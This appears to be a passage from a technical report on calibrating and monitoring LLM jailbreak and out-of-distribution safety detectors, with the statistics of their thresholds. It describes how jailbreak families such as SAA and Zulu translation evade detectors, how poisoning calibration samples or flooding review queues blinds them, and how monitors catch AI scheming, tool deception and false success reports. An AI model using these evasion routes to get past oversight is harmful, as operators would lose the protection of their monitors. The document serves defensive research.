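Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured how a model update changes the false-alarm rate at a fixed threshold. Their detector was a linear classifier on a model's activations, with the threshold set for 1% false alarms. In 18 comparisons covering 16 public updates, they replaced the model with an updated version and changed nothing else. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in eight of the first nine comparisons. In the other nine, it at least doubled in two and fell by half or more in one. The two groups differed in both the kind of update and how the model received the prompt, so the reason for the gap is unclear.

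In the worst case, the false-alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058, so a developer who checked only AUROC would have missed the increase. Raising every score by the same amount can produce this pattern. If acceptable prompts' scores are normally distributed and the threshold is 2.33 standard deviations above their mean, raising every score by 1.3 standard deviations puts 15% of acceptable prompts above the threshold. The order of the scores doesn't change, so AUROC stays the same.

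*When to Assist and What to Suggest (2026)* found a similar sensitivity in small models that decide when an assistant should offer a hint. The threshold for a 2% false-alarm budget varied more than threefold across six models. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust (2026)* recommends retraining an embedding-based safety classifier after every model update, because the classifiers it tested failed once embeddings drifted by 1% to 2%. But it simulated the drift by perturbing the embeddings, whereas the public updates in Shire and Kim's comparisons left the ranking almost intact, so a new threshold was enough.

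To get that threshold, they ran stored acceptable prompts through the updated model and recalibrated on the new scores. This brought the average false-alarm rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times the target, without new labels. With a distance detector, the operator also has to recompute the reference vectors.

The stored prompts must be kept free of harmful ones. With 1,000 stored prompts and an allowed false-alarm rate of 1%, the threshold is the tenth largest score, so ten harmful prompts with very high scores can determine it. When Shire and Kim replaced 1% of a stored set with the harmful prompts that scored highest, the recalibrated detector caught at most 1.7% of harmful prompts. Recalibrating on old prompts also doesn't account for changes in what users write.

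### A detector based on neighbours in every layer

Tehabsim and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on calibration and real users. Their study centres on the jailbreak detector MTK (manifold trajectory kinetics). Zhang, Zhao and colleagues designed MTK to use the order of a prompt's neighbours instead of how far away they are (*Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, 2026).

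MTK stores 800 benign prompts and 800 malicious ones, which are plain harmful requests, not jailbreaks. At each layer of the language model, MTK takes the vector of the new prompt's last token and sorts all 1,600 stored prompts by their distance from it. It finds the ten nearest benign prompts and averages their positions in the sorted list. If the ten nearest prompts are all benign, they hold positions 1 to 10 and the average is 5.5. If the 20 nearest prompts are malicious and the next ten are benign, the average is 25.5.

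In general, if mⱼ malicious prompts are nearer than the j-th nearest benign prompt, the value for k benign neighbours is

r = (k + 1)/2 + (m₁ + … + m_k)/k.

Zhang and colleagues call the sequence of values from all layers a trajectory. They expect a jailbreak to lie near malicious prompts in some layers and drift towards benign ones in later layers, as the disguise takes effect. An isolation forest, fitted only to benign trajectories, scores each trajectory. It repeatedly splits the data at random values, and a trajectory isolated after few splits counts as unusual. Zhang and colleagues report that MTK caught 95% of one type of jailbreak on Llama-2, with 5% false alarms.

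### Curated prompts and real users

Tehabsim and colleagues tested MTK alongside three other detectors that read model internals. GradSafe compares the gradients a prompt produces with those of safe and unsafe examples, HiddenDetect compares activations with a direction associated with refusals, and the linear probe is a classifier trained on MTK's 1,600 stored prompts. The baseline was windowed perplexity, which measures how improbable each stretch of text is under a language model. They ran all five on four chat models and twelve families of published jailbreaks, none of which had been adapted to these detectors.

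They set each threshold for 5% false alarms on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated instruction dataset, as Zhang and colleagues had done in some of their tests. They then measured false alarms on 500 harmless prompts written by real users, taken from ToxicChat.

| Detector, with a 5% budget | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 11.6% | 27.2% | 25.2% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 12.4% | 16.6% | 16.4% |
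| GradSafe | 7.8% | 11.0% | 30.4% | 26.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 6.8% | 2.6% | 9.8% |
| Windowed perplexity | 16.2% | 12.2% | 13.8% | 17.4% |

With 200 calibration prompts, a false-alarm rate of up to about 9% could be due to chance. Most of the rates in the table are well above that, except HiddenDetect's. On WildChat, a second collection of real users' prompts, the thresholds produced false-alarm rates above the budget in 19 of 20 combinations of detector and model. MTK's 27.2% rate on Mistral also suggests, by the total variation bound, that ε between Dolly and ToxicChat is at least about 22 percentage points.

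Tehabsim and colleagues ruled out two simple explanations for the false alarms. Calibrating MTK on equally small samples of ToxicChat gave fewer false alarms than calibrating on Dolly, so the size of the calibration set was not the cause. Removing WildChat prompts with obvious signs of a jailbreak changed little. A more likely cause, for MTK and the linear probe, is that 300 of the 800 benign reference prompts also come from Dolly. They had removed exact overlaps, but other Dolly prompts still scored lower than real users' prompts, which lowered the threshold. Taking reference and calibration prompts from the same source can therefore make the threshold too low for prompts from other sources, even when the two sets share no prompts.

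Thresholds transferred better between ToxicChat and WildChat, though not perfectly. Traffic from a comparable service is probably a better substitute for an operator's own traffic than a curated dataset is.

### What detection remains after recalibration

Tehabsim and colleagues next recalibrated on about 1,000 ToxicChat prompts. This brought MTK's false-alarm rates to between 3.2% and 5.4%, but its average detection rate over the twelve families fell from 96.5% to 57.0% on Llama-2 and from 93.3% to 74.2% on Llama-3. Much of the earlier detection depended on a threshold low enough to flag a large share of harmless prompts.

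The averages hide families that MTK almost entirely missed, despite a high AUROC:

| Attack family and model | AUROC | Detection with a 5% budget |
|---|---|---|
| SAA (template and optimised suffix), Llama-3 | 0.918 | 0.2% |
| Translation into Zulu, Llama-2 | 0.902 | 3.4% |
| AutoDAN (evolved templates), Mistral | 0.925 | 10.8% |
| SAA, Llama-2 | 0.942 | 11.4% |
| DrAttack (request split into parts), Mistral | 0.928 | 12.4% |

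Some of these failures occur because scores bunch together just below the threshold. On Llama-2, MTK's detection of SAA rose from 11.4% to 100% as the false-alarm rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%. A slightly different calibration sample could therefore change the result for this family from a serious failure to a success. The failure on Llama-3 was more stable.

In a further test on 850 different harmful requests, removing the SAA suffix raised MTK's detection rate from 11% to 94% on Llama-2 and from under 1% to 97% on Llama-3. Windowed perplexity, by contrast, caught every SAA prompt on three of the four models, even at a 1% false-alarm rate, because the suffix is improbable text. But it missed most of the fluent attacks.

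With a false-alarm budget of 1%, no detector that reads model internals averaged more than 41.6% detection on any model, a rate the linear probe reached on Llama-3. MTK had the highest average AUROC on that model, 0.962, but its average detection rate was 17.4%. These averages weight every family equally, whatever its size.

### Repairing one gap and opening another

An operator who discovers a missed attack may add similar examples to the detector's stored prompts. Tehabsim and colleagues tested this by replacing 200 of MTK's 800 malicious prompts with prompts built like SAA attacks. None of the replacements appeared in the test set. They refitted the isolation forest and recalibrated the threshold each time, and averaged the results over three draws of stored prompts.

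| Model | SAA detection before | SAA detection after | Average of the other families before | Average of the other families after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 0.2% | 100% | 78.5% | 72.7% |
| Vicuna | 1.1% | 100% | 56.3% | 49.2% |
| Llama-2 | 4.0% | 70.6% | 61.0% | 56.4% |
| Mistral | 43.8% | 32.4% | 47.2% | 9.5% |

As a control, they replaced the same 200 prompts with ordinary malicious ones. SAA detection stayed near zero on Llama-3 and Vicuna, so the attack-like prompts caused the improvement on those models. On Llama-2, the control lowered detection of the other families by about as much as the attack-like prompts did, so that loss may have little to do with SAA. On Mistral, detection of the other families was 41.7% with the control, so the attack-like prompts caused most of the drop to 9.5%.

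MTK's formula explains why the replacement can work. On three of the models, SAA prompts originally had fewer malicious neighbours than ordinary benign prompts did. Some of the added malicious examples are closer to the SAA prompts than the benign neighbours are, which raises r for the SAA prompts. But the added examples also change r for every other prompt, including the benign ones that define normal behaviour. Any change to the stored prompts therefore requires a new threshold and a new test on every attack family.

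MTK also seems to perform near its best with the released settings. Among 50 random draws of stored prompts, test prompts and forest, the draw in the released code had the highest average AUROC on three models and the second highest on the fourth.

### Zero false alarms in calibration, 69 in use

Xiao (2026), in *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, found a similar failure in a detector that checks AI agents' replies instead of prompts. An agent that reads a message containing hidden instructions may copy them into its reply and pass them on to other agents. DonkeyRail, the detector Xiao tested, measures how much of a reply's wording overlaps with the records the agent has read and raises an alert if the overlap is too high. It flags closeness rather than distance, but its threshold depends on calibration data in the same way.

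Xiao collected 192 legitimate replies from each of two language models and set a threshold for each model that allowed at most three alerts, but none occurred. Xiao then changed the request templates and record formats while keeping the same four tasks (acknowledging a message, quoting a record, paraphrasing one and reusing one as a template). With the same thresholds, 15 of 192 legitimate replies from GPT-6 Luna (7.8%) and 69 of 192 from GPT-6.1 Sol (35.9%) triggered alerts. No test replies had triggered alerts in an earlier experiment, where they shared templates with the replies used to set the thresholds.

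The 192 replies in the calibration set came from 24 templates, with eight replies each. If the replies were all independent, zero alerts would imply a rate below about 1.6% with 95% confidence. But if all eight replies from a template behave alike, the set contains only 24 independent observations, and zero alerts are compatible with a rate of up to 12%. That could explain the 7.8%, but hardly the 35.9%. Xiao changed the templates and the record formats together, so we can't tell which mattered more.

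The stricter threshold also made the detector much less useful. Of 19 Luna replies whose hidden instruction influenced two later agents, DonkeyRail caught 11 at its default threshold and one after calibration.

### Calibrating on recent traffic

The most direct remedy is to take calibration prompts from the service's own recent traffic. Bista and colleagues recommend finishing training and validation, freezing the score, calibrating on separate legitimate examples, and only then deploying. After any change to the score, the operator starts again with fresh examples. Bista and colleagues suggest using at least 1,000 examples and having people review everything until that many are available.

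The operator has to draw the calibration prompts from all traffic, including prompts that the detector flagged. Most prompts that passed are acceptable, but they all scored below the old threshold, so recalibrating on them alone lowers it. With a target false-alarm rate of 1% and unchanged traffic, the second threshold flags the 1% that the first flagged, plus 1% of the remaining 99%. The m-th threshold has a false-alarm rate of 1 − 0.99ᵐ, so an operator who recalibrates this way every month would reach 11% with the twelfth threshold. To avoid this, the operator can take a random sample before the detector runs and have people remove the bad prompts.

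Reviewers can also measure the current error rates. Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak (2025), in *ASAT*, use a sampling scheme that appeared earlier in *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* (2024). People label every flagged input and a random share p of the others, and each sampled input counts 1/p times. Suppose the shop receives 10,000 messages in a week and flags 200, of which 150 turn out to be acceptable. Reviewers also read a random 5% of the 9,800 messages that passed (490 messages) and find two bad ones. An estimated 488/0.05 = 9,760 acceptable messages and 2/0.05 = 40 bad messages therefore passed. The estimated false-alarm rate is 150/9,910, or 1.5%, and the estimated detection rate is 50/90, or 56%. The detection rate is very uncertain, because finding two bad messages in the sample is compatible with about 5 to 144 among all the messages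 that passed that week.

Yamada and colleagues use such labels to keep the miss rate under a limit. They call the miss rate the false positive rate because familiar inputs are their positive class. Their method adjusts both the score and the threshold as labelled outliers accumulate. In tests on images, the miss rate exceeded the limit only temporarily when the outliers changed.

### Thresholds that adjust themselves

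An adaptive threshold moves after every acceptable prompt. It goes up by η(1 − α) if the detector flagged the prompt and down by ηα if it did not, where η is a step size that the operator chooses. With α at 1%, one false alarm raises the threshold as much as 99 correct passes lower it. After T acceptable prompts with F false alarms, the threshold has moved from τ₀ to

τ_T = τ₀ + η(F(1 − α) − (T − F)α) = τ₀ + η(F − αT).

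Rearranging gives the realised false-alarm rate:

F/T = α + (τ_T − τ₀)/(ηT).

If the scores stay within a fixed range, so does the threshold, and the last term shrinks towards zero as T grows. The average false-alarm rate therefore approaches α no matter how the users change, without assuming exchangeability. *Green SARC* (Besanson, 2026) reports that a similar adaptive method restored the intended error rate after the data shifted, in a test of forecasting token costs on real chat traffic. The guarantee covers only the long-run average, so a month with far too many false alarms can be offset by a month with almost none.

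The rule requires a label for each prompt, acceptable or not. If people review the flagged prompts and the software treats the rest as acceptable, the error is small as long as bad prompts are rare. A correctly flagged bad prompt then does not change the threshold.

### How a rolling threshold can accept a rise in bad prompts

A rolling threshold is simpler. Every day the operator sets it to the 99th percentile of the scores from, say, the last 30 days. If nobody removes bad prompts from that window, the threshold flags 1% of all traffic, whatever the traffic contains. With a share π of bad prompts,

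(1 − π)·FPR + π·TPR = 1%.

When π rises, the threshold has to rise too, which lowers both rates. The table compares a fixed threshold of 2.33 with a rolling one after the window has filled with the new mix. It uses the earlier example, in which acceptable scores have mean 0, bad scores have mean 2, and both have standard deviation 1.

| Share of bad prompts | Fixed: share of traffic flagged | Fixed: detection rate | Rolling: share of traffic flagged | Rolling: detection rate | Rolling: bad prompts passed per 10,000 |
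|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 1.0% | 37% | 1.0% | 37% | Almost none |
| 1% | 1.4% | 37% | 1.0% | 32% | 68 |
| 5% | 2.8% | 37% | 1.0% | 17% | 415 |
| 10% | 4.6% | 37% | 1.0% | 10% | 904 |

With the fixed threshold, the number of flags almost quintuples and somebody will probably investigate, whereas with the rolling one, the dashboard still shows 1% every day while the detector misses more and more. An attacker can cause these misses deliberately by sending many high-scoring prompts before the harmful one. Shire and Kim tried such an attack on a threshold recalibrated from unlabelled traffic. When they poisoned 2% of the sample, the detector caught less than 2% of harmful prompts.

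Removing known bad prompts from the window helps, but reviewers who read only flagged prompts will miss the bad ones that passed, and those will stay in the window. The operator can also keep applying the original threshold in the background, without flagging anything, to see whether the share of high scores is growing. For the same reason, it is useful to require a person's approval before the threshold rises beyond a set limit.

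### A running test of the budget

The operator needs to decide whether a rise in flags is more than chance. An ordinary statistical test with a 5% chance of a false alert will eventually give one if the operator repeats it every evening. Li and colleagues include a sequential test in SCOPE that allows the operator to check the flags after every message.

Let b be the budget and a the higher flag rate that the operator wants to detect, fixed in advance. The test starts with a value of 1 and multiplies it by a/b for each flagged prompt and by (1 − a)/(1 − b) for each unflagged one. These factors compare how probable each outcome is under the two rates. With a budget of 1% and an alternative of 5%, a flag multiplies the value by 0.05/0.01 = 5, and an unflagged prompt multiplies it by 0.95/0.99 ≈ 0.96. If the true probability of a flag is q, the average factor is

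q·(a/b) + (1 − q)·(1 − a)/(1 − b).

At q = 1% this is 0.05 + 0.95 = 1, and it is lower for any smaller q. The value therefore behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with £1 and makes only fair or unfavourable bets. If the gambler had more than a 5% chance of ever reaching £20, stopping there would leave more than £1 on average, which is impossible with such bets. So if the flag rate never exceeds 1%, the value has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however often the operator checks, a result known as Ville's inequality.

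If the detector flags 5 of the first 100 messages, the value is 5⁵ × 0.9596⁹⁵ ≈ 62, which is strong evidence that its false-alarm rate is over budget. If it flags only one, the value is 0.08.

The alternative determines which increases the test can detect. The table gives the approximate average number of messages before the value reaches 20.

| True share flagged | Alternative of 5% | Alternative of 2% |
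|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90 | 130 |
| 3% | 430 | 300 |
| 2% | May never reach 20 | 830 |

With an alternative of 5%, the value tends to shrink whenever the true share is below 2.5%, so the test may miss a doubling of the false-alarm rate. An alternative of 2% is better for detecting small increases.

A long quiet period also delays detection. After 1,000 messages at exactly 1%, the value is typically around 10⁻¹¹, and a later rise to 5% would take nearly 700 messages to detect instead of 90. A cumulative-sum test solves this by resetting the value to 1 whenever it falls below 1. The 5% guarantee then no longer holds, because a test that keeps restarting will eventually give a false alert. But with a limit of 10,000 instead of 20, false alerts are at least 10,000 messages apart on average, and a rise to 5% takes about 240 messages to detect.

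The test's budget, b, has to be at least the threshold's true false-alarm rate. With 999 calibration prompts, an unlucky threshold can flag 1.6% of unchanged traffic, so an operator who wants alerts only when traffic changes can set b to 1.6%. The bound also assumes that the chance of a flag stays within b whatever came before, which isn't true when one customer sends the same odd message five times.

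An alert doesn't show why more messages are being flagged. Li and colleagues ran the test on the bank requests that a language model had paraphrased without changing what the customer wanted. With Mahalanobis distance, it gave an alert on every stream, compared with about 1% of the control streams of ordinary film reviews. Recalibrating is the right response if the shop's customers have started using AI tools to tidy up their messages, but it would hide attacks if those were the cause of the extra flags. Someone therefore has to read a sample of the flagged messages before changing the threshold.

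Bad prompts with low scores never affect the test. In *Regime-Conditional Verification*, Sandoval and Topcu (2026) make the same point about a safety classifier's block rate, which does not rise when harmful messages pass. They instead train a second model on labelled examples to estimate how likely each verdict is to be wrong, and run cumulative-sum tests on those estimates. In simulated campaigns from ten kinds of harm absent from the second model's training data, the tests always gave an alert, typically when the campaign had reached 11.5% of traffic. A language model then labelled recent cases, and updating the second model with these labels restored performance in 79 of 100 episodes within a limited labelling budget. A distance detector would need a similar supply of labels, at least from a random sample of the messages that passed.

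### Comparing whole batches

An older approach looks for any difference between a batch of recent inputs and stored data. SafeML, a monitoring method for classifiers, does this by measuring statistical distances between the distributions of individual features. Its early versions had no rule for how large the batch should be or how large a distance should cause concern. *Keep your Distance* (Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues, July 2022) proposed rules for both and tried them on traffic signs and a driving simulator.

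They chose the batch size by power analysis, which calculates how many samples a test needs to detect a difference of a given size. The largest sample size this gave in the simulator was 91. They multiplied it by 1.3 as a safety margin and used 120, which matched four seconds of video. They set the distance threshold by starting from the distance between the training data and the test examples the classifier got wrong, then raising it in steps of a tenth of a standard deviation until it acceptably separated batches with good accuracy from batches with bad accuracy. This worked much less well for simulated dangerous driving than for moderate driving. Setting the threshold this way also requires labelled errors, which a new prompt detector rarely has.

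A batch test with 5% false alerts needs about 16/d² prompts in each of its two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of d standard deviations in the average score. That is 100 prompts for a shift of 0.4 and 1,600 for a shift of 0.1. Suppose 4% of the shop's messages are of a new kind that scores 3 standard deviations above the old average, and the detector flags them all. The false-alarm rate rises from 1% to 5%, but the average score rises by only 0.12 standard deviations, so the batch test needs about 1,100 messages in each group. The sequential test detects the same change after about 90 messages because it uses only whether each score is above the threshold.

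A batch test also needs its own calibration, with batches of the size it will use. *Recursive Governance (2026)* describes a monitor that compares the average embedding of an agent's last 100 reasoning texts with that of 500 stored ones. Splitting the 500 into two halves to set the threshold makes it too low, because an average of 100 vectors has 2.5 times the variance of an average of 250. A threshold set this way was meant to give 5% false alerts, but an agent whose behaviour had not changed exceeded it about 90% of the time. Drawing stored samples of the same sizes as in the real comparison corrects this.

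Even a well-calibrated batch test can detect differences that have little effect on the detector's false-alarm rate. In Shire and Kim's first group of updates, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which looks for any change between two sets of scores, raised an alert in 46% of the cases where the false-alarm rate had stayed within a factor of two. A check that used the mean and spread of the new scores to estimate the false-alarm rate at the threshold raised an alert in only 10% of those cases and still found 92% of the harmful changes.

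## Acting on a flag

A false alarm does the shop almost no harm if the software only records it, but the shop may lose a customer if the assistant refuses to answer. The operator therefore has to choose the response to a flag together with the acceptable false-alarm rate.

### What a flag can trigger

- **Logging only.** The customer notices nothing, and staff can study the flags later. Logging prevents no harm at the time, so it suits a new detector or a mistake that the shop can undo, such as a refund.
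- **A clarifying question.** An honest customer with an odd request loses a few seconds. A dishonest one can lie, so the question helps more with unclear messages than with attacks.
- **A more restricted model.** The message goes to a version of the assistant that can quote the returns policy but can't open customer accounts. Honest customers get a less useful answer, and attackers can do less damage.
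- **Human review.** If the message waits for a reviewer, the shop pays for staff time and the customer for the delay. If the assistant answers first, the review prevents no more harm than logging does.
- **Refusal.** This stops the request, but a false alarm turns away a real customer, and an attacker learns to reword the prompt.

Let p be the probability that a flagged message is bad. If a response costs h per flag, costs a further f when the message is acceptable, and prevents a share e of the harm, its expected cost is

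h + (1 − p)·f + p·(1 − e)·c_M,

where c_M is the cost of a miss. The table uses invented figures, with a miss costing £50 as before.

| Response | h | f | e | Cheapest when p is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logging only | £0 | £0 | 0% | below 0.3% |
| Clarifying question | £0 | £0.05 | 30% | 0.3% to 1% |
| Restricted model | £0 | £0.20 | 60% | 1% to 4% |
| Review before the answer | £1 | £0 | 100% | 4% to 95% |
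| Refusal | £0 | £20 | 100% | above 95% |

In the earlier example with one bad prompt in 10,000 and a 1% false-alarm rate, only about 0.4% of flags were correct. At these prices, a clarifying question is worth asking after such a flag, but refusing is not, because it would cost about £20 per flag to avoid an expected loss of 20p. If a miss cost £50,000, the expected loss would be £200 per flag, and review would be the cheapest response. The cost of a review is easy to measure. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), a paper on content moderation, calculates it by multiplying review time by the reviewers' hourly rate.

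Bista and colleagues base the response on the conformal p-value, which requires no estimate of p. Emails with a p-value above 0.10 go straight through, those between 0.01 and 0.10 go to an analyst, and those between 0.005 and 0.01 go to a specialist. The software blocks the rest, but staff can reverse the block. With these cutoffs, an analyst would read about 900 of every 10,000 legitimate emails, which few services would have the staff to do.

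A flag can also be one of several inputs to a decision. *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues, 2025) simulates a convoy of self-driving vehicles that read traffic signs. A probabilistic model combines the out-of-distribution flag with speed, distance and sensor quality, and selects one of six states, from normal driving to a fallback form of cruise control. A flag makes the fallback more likely even if speed and distance look normal.

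*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) suggests running further targeted checks after an alarm. A slow check by a reasoning model is practical if it runs on only 1% of messages, but its failures must not go unnoticed. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) found that three reasoning models limited to 16 tokens returned no valid scores in 100 attempts each, and that the software treated their empty answers as a default score. A missing score should therefore count as a flag.

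### How many false alarms the reviewers can handle

Suppose the shop has four reviewers who can each read 20 flagged messages an hour for six hours a day, or 480 a day in total. The shop reserves a fifth of their time for random samples of messages that passed, which leaves time for 384 flagged messages a day. It receives 50,000 messages a day, of which at most 50 are bad.

If K is the number of flags that staff can read, N the number of messages and B the number of bad ones, the largest affordable false-alarm rate is

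(K − B) / (N − B).

This assumes that the detector flags every bad message, which is the worst case for the workload. Here the rate is 334/49,950, or 0.67%.

| Reviewers | Flags they can read per day | Largest affordable false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 0.09% |
| 2 | 192 | 0.28% |
| 4 | 384 | 0.67% |
| 8 | 768 | 1.44% |

A budget of 1% would require six reviewers. The calculated rate is a ceiling only on the average across calibration sets, so an unlucky set can push the true rate above it. If the shop uses the 24th-highest of 4,999 calibration scores as its threshold, the average rate is 0.48%, and the shop can be 95% confident that its true rate is below 0.67%.

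Correct flags take up reviewers' time too. In an example from Bista and colleagues, a team receives 50,000 emails a day, 1% of them phishing. At the example's detection rate of 90%, about 450 of the daily flags are correct and about 500 are false. Bista and colleagues argue that the false-alarm rate determines the workload, not the detection rate, but this holds only when bad messages are much rarer than in their example.

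The false-alarm rate on live traffic can be several times the rate set in calibration, as it was for detectors calibrated on curated prompts. At five times 0.67%, the four reviewers would end the first day with over 1,300 unread flags. The operator has to decide in advance whether flagged messages wait for review or go through unread. If they go through, an attacker can fill the queue with odd but harmless messages and then send a harmful one.

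When reviewers have time to read only some cases, the most useful measure is how many bad cases they find in the ones they read. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) used this measure for detecting AI agents' false reports of success. The 10% of records that a small word-frequency classifier scored highest contained 72% of the false reports, compared with 13% for the best language-model judge.

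Staff also need time to help customers whom the software wrongly refused. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) uses confirmed safe examples to rank the most likely false alarms first. The original decisions stand until someone reviews them.

### Combining the distance with a safety classifier

As with several distance scores, the operator can split the false-alarm budget between the two scores and flag a message if either exceeds its own threshold. Alternatively, the operator can add the scores, usually with weights, and calibrate one threshold on the sum.

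The better choice depends on how bad messages differ from acceptable ones. In the table, both scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for acceptable messages, the scores are independent, and each rule may flag at most 1% of acceptable messages.

| Effect of a bad message on the scores | Classifier alone | Either score, 0.5% each | Equal sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises the classifier score by 3 | 75% | 67% | 42% |
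| Raises the distance by 2 | 1% | 29% | 18% |
| Raises both by 1.5 | 20% | 26% | 42% |

The either-score rule works better when the two scores catch different messages, and the sum works better when both give weak evidence about the same message. Adding the distance reduces detection of harms the classifier already recognises. An operator who can't accept that loss can give the classifier most of the budget.

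Feng and colleagues use the weighted sum S_guard + λ·S_OOD, where S_guard is the score of a guard model and S_OOD is the distance or another measure of unfamiliarity. They choose the largest λ that does not lower the detection of familiar unsafe conversations at a 1% false-alarm rate. But if the guard model is very confident that a conversation is safe, its low score can outweigh a large distance in the sum, even though the distance was included to catch such cases.

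### A benchmark of unseen failures

In May 2026, Feng and colleagues published MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), which tests this combination on the seven kinds of failure they kept out of the training data. Commercial guard models have learned from so much safety data that it is hard to find a kind of failure they haven't seen, so the researchers trained their own on 85,164 labelled conversations. The prompts came from hh-rlhf, and a language model wrote replies of varying harmfulness.

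One unfamiliarity score was the Mahalanobis distance of the guard model's last-layer, last-token activations from those of safe training conversations. The other was perplexity under a model trained on the same conversations. The table gives detection rates for monitors built on Gemma 2 9B, with the threshold set for 1% false alarms.

| Conversations | Guard model alone | With Mahalanobis distance | With Mahalanobis distance and perplexity |
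|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| False claims about tool calls | 0.6% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming (planning harm while avoiding detection) | 37.1% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Attempts to control the user | 82.7% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| **Average of the seven** | 31.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% |
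| Familiar unsafe conversations | 90.8% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| **Published average, all eight** | 38.8% | 44.8% | 45.7% |

The published averages, including the 46% mentioned earlier, also count the familiar unsafe conversations. The full combination caught 39% of the unseen failures. Its improvement over the guard model is about the same whether or not the familiar conversations are counted, and jailbreaks account for over 40% of that improvement.

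Insecure code and both kinds of tool deception went almost undetected. Adding perplexity to distance made detection of tool deception worse, probably because perplexity averages over every token and only a few tokens in these conversations are odd.

The benefit also depends on the allowed false-alarm rate. At a rate of 0.5%, adding Mahalanobis distance raised the average over all eight sets only from 33.7% to 34.9%, while at 2% it raised the average from 44.1% to 56.3%. (The same appendix lists 43.1% for the 1% rate, not 44.8%.) An operator who can tolerate very few false alarms should therefore expect less improvement.

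Feng and colleagues say that adding the detectors helped more than making the guard model 20 times larger. This is true of the Qwen models, where the smallest with both detectors averaged 36.7% and the largest without them averaged 36.0%. But among the Gemma models, the largest without the detectors did better, reaching 40.4%, compared with 34.8% for the smallest with both.

They also tested the guard model on each of the seven failures in turn, after training it on the other six. The average detection rate was 52%, compared with 39% for distance and perplexity. Part of this gain comes from related examples, because some of the failures resemble one another, especially the two kinds of tool deception. Even so, an operator who can collect labelled failures should do so before relying on distance to detect them.

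These monitors score whole conversations, including the replies, so they can only run after the assistant has written something. In three of the seven sets (scheming, flattery and control), the prompts are ordinary and only the replies are bad, so no detector that reads only the prompt could catch them. *PROOD* (Tint, 2025) also scores prompts with their replies, and reports that F1 rose by up to 6.3 points over earlier methods, from 0.871 to 0.934. A detector that waits for the reply can't stop the model from generating it, but can stop the model from showing the reply or acting on it.

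### The price of unfamiliar but harmless conversations

The guard model alone raised no false alarms on Feng and colleagues' 500 safe conversations in machine-translated Swahili. Adding perplexity raised the false-alarm rate to 10.9%, and adding Mahalanobis distance instead raised it to 98.4%. Feng and colleagues then added 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the data used to compute the Mahalanobis score. The false-alarm rate fell to 7.6%, and the average detection rate stayed at 44.8%.

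A few examples can change the distance this much because the formula divides by the variance of the reference data. Suppose Swahili moves a conversation a distance y along an axis where that variance, v, is tiny. The axis then adds y²/v to the squared distance. Adding m Swahili examples to n reference conversations raises the variance by about (m/n)·y², so the axis can then add at most about n/m. With n = 10,000, m = 20, y = 10 and v = 0.01, its contribution falls from 10,000 to about 480.

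The repair will probably also lower the scores of harmful conversations in Swahili, because the extra variance applies to everything that lies in the same direction. The benchmark contains no such conversations, so the test could not measure this effect. The false-alarm rate of 7.6% is still far above the 1% budget, and machine translations may differ from what Swahili speakers write.

### Who approves an addition

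Someone has to confirm that a flagged conversation is harmless before it enters the reference set. That person needs to read the conversation's language and know the service's policy, and should not be under pressure to clear the queue. A second reader can check a sample of the decisions. Limiting how many additions come from one customer also helps, because an attacker could send dozens of odd but harmless messages to widen the trusted region toward a later attack.

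ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, covers several of these steps. It requires organisations to repeat their data checks when they revise a model in response to user feedback or continuous learning. It recommends that operators be able to restore a known good state, which for a detector means keeping earlier versions of the reference set and threshold. Operators must also tell users how the service will use their data, including whether employees review it or the operator retrains on it.

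The threshold needs recalibrating after every addition, as it does after any change to the reference set. Additions generally bring messages closer to the reference data, so the old threshold will tend to be too high and the detector will miss more out-of-distribution messages. If additions are approved in weekly batches, one recalibration and one new test cover the whole batch. If Swahili speakers are now part of the expected traffic, the calibration set needs their messages as well.

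### Retraining on flagged prompts

*AdaptiveGuard*, published in September 2025, uses flags to teach a safety classifier new attacks. Staff at Transurban, a toll-road company with a customer-service assistant, co-wrote the paper. The classifier is a small language model, GPT-2, trained on 6,905 safe and 12,233 unsafe prompts of under 100 characters. Training also used 17,176 jailbreaks to push unfamiliar prompts away from familiar ones, so the detector started with examples of attacks.

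The threshold is the 99th percentile of the training prompts' distances. The test set contained 1,050 jailbreaks, 105 for each of ten methods, and 954 ordinary prompts (314 safe and 640 unsafe). The detector found 95.5% of the jailbreaks with a precision of 96.8%. These figures imply that it flagged about 3.5% of the ordinary prompts, rather than the 1% expected from the threshold, probably partly because prompts used to fit the mean and covariance lie closer to the mean than new ones do. One of the ten attack methods was translation into Zulu, but the test contained no unusual but harmless prompts, such as an innocent question in Zulu.

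Each flag triggers a small update to the classifier. In the experiments, the classifier reached its best detection rate on a new attack after a median of two updates, with a range of 2 to 38 across attacks. LlamaGuard, a larger guard model updated in the same way, needed a median of four. After learning all ten attacks in sequence, a single classifier blocked every test prompt from each attack.

But every update used a jailbreak that the detector had correctly flagged. If 10 of every 10,000 live prompts were new attacks, the detector would also flag about 350 other prompts, so about 97% of the updates would come from false alarms. If the software labels them all unsafe, the classifier will learn to block ordinary messages.

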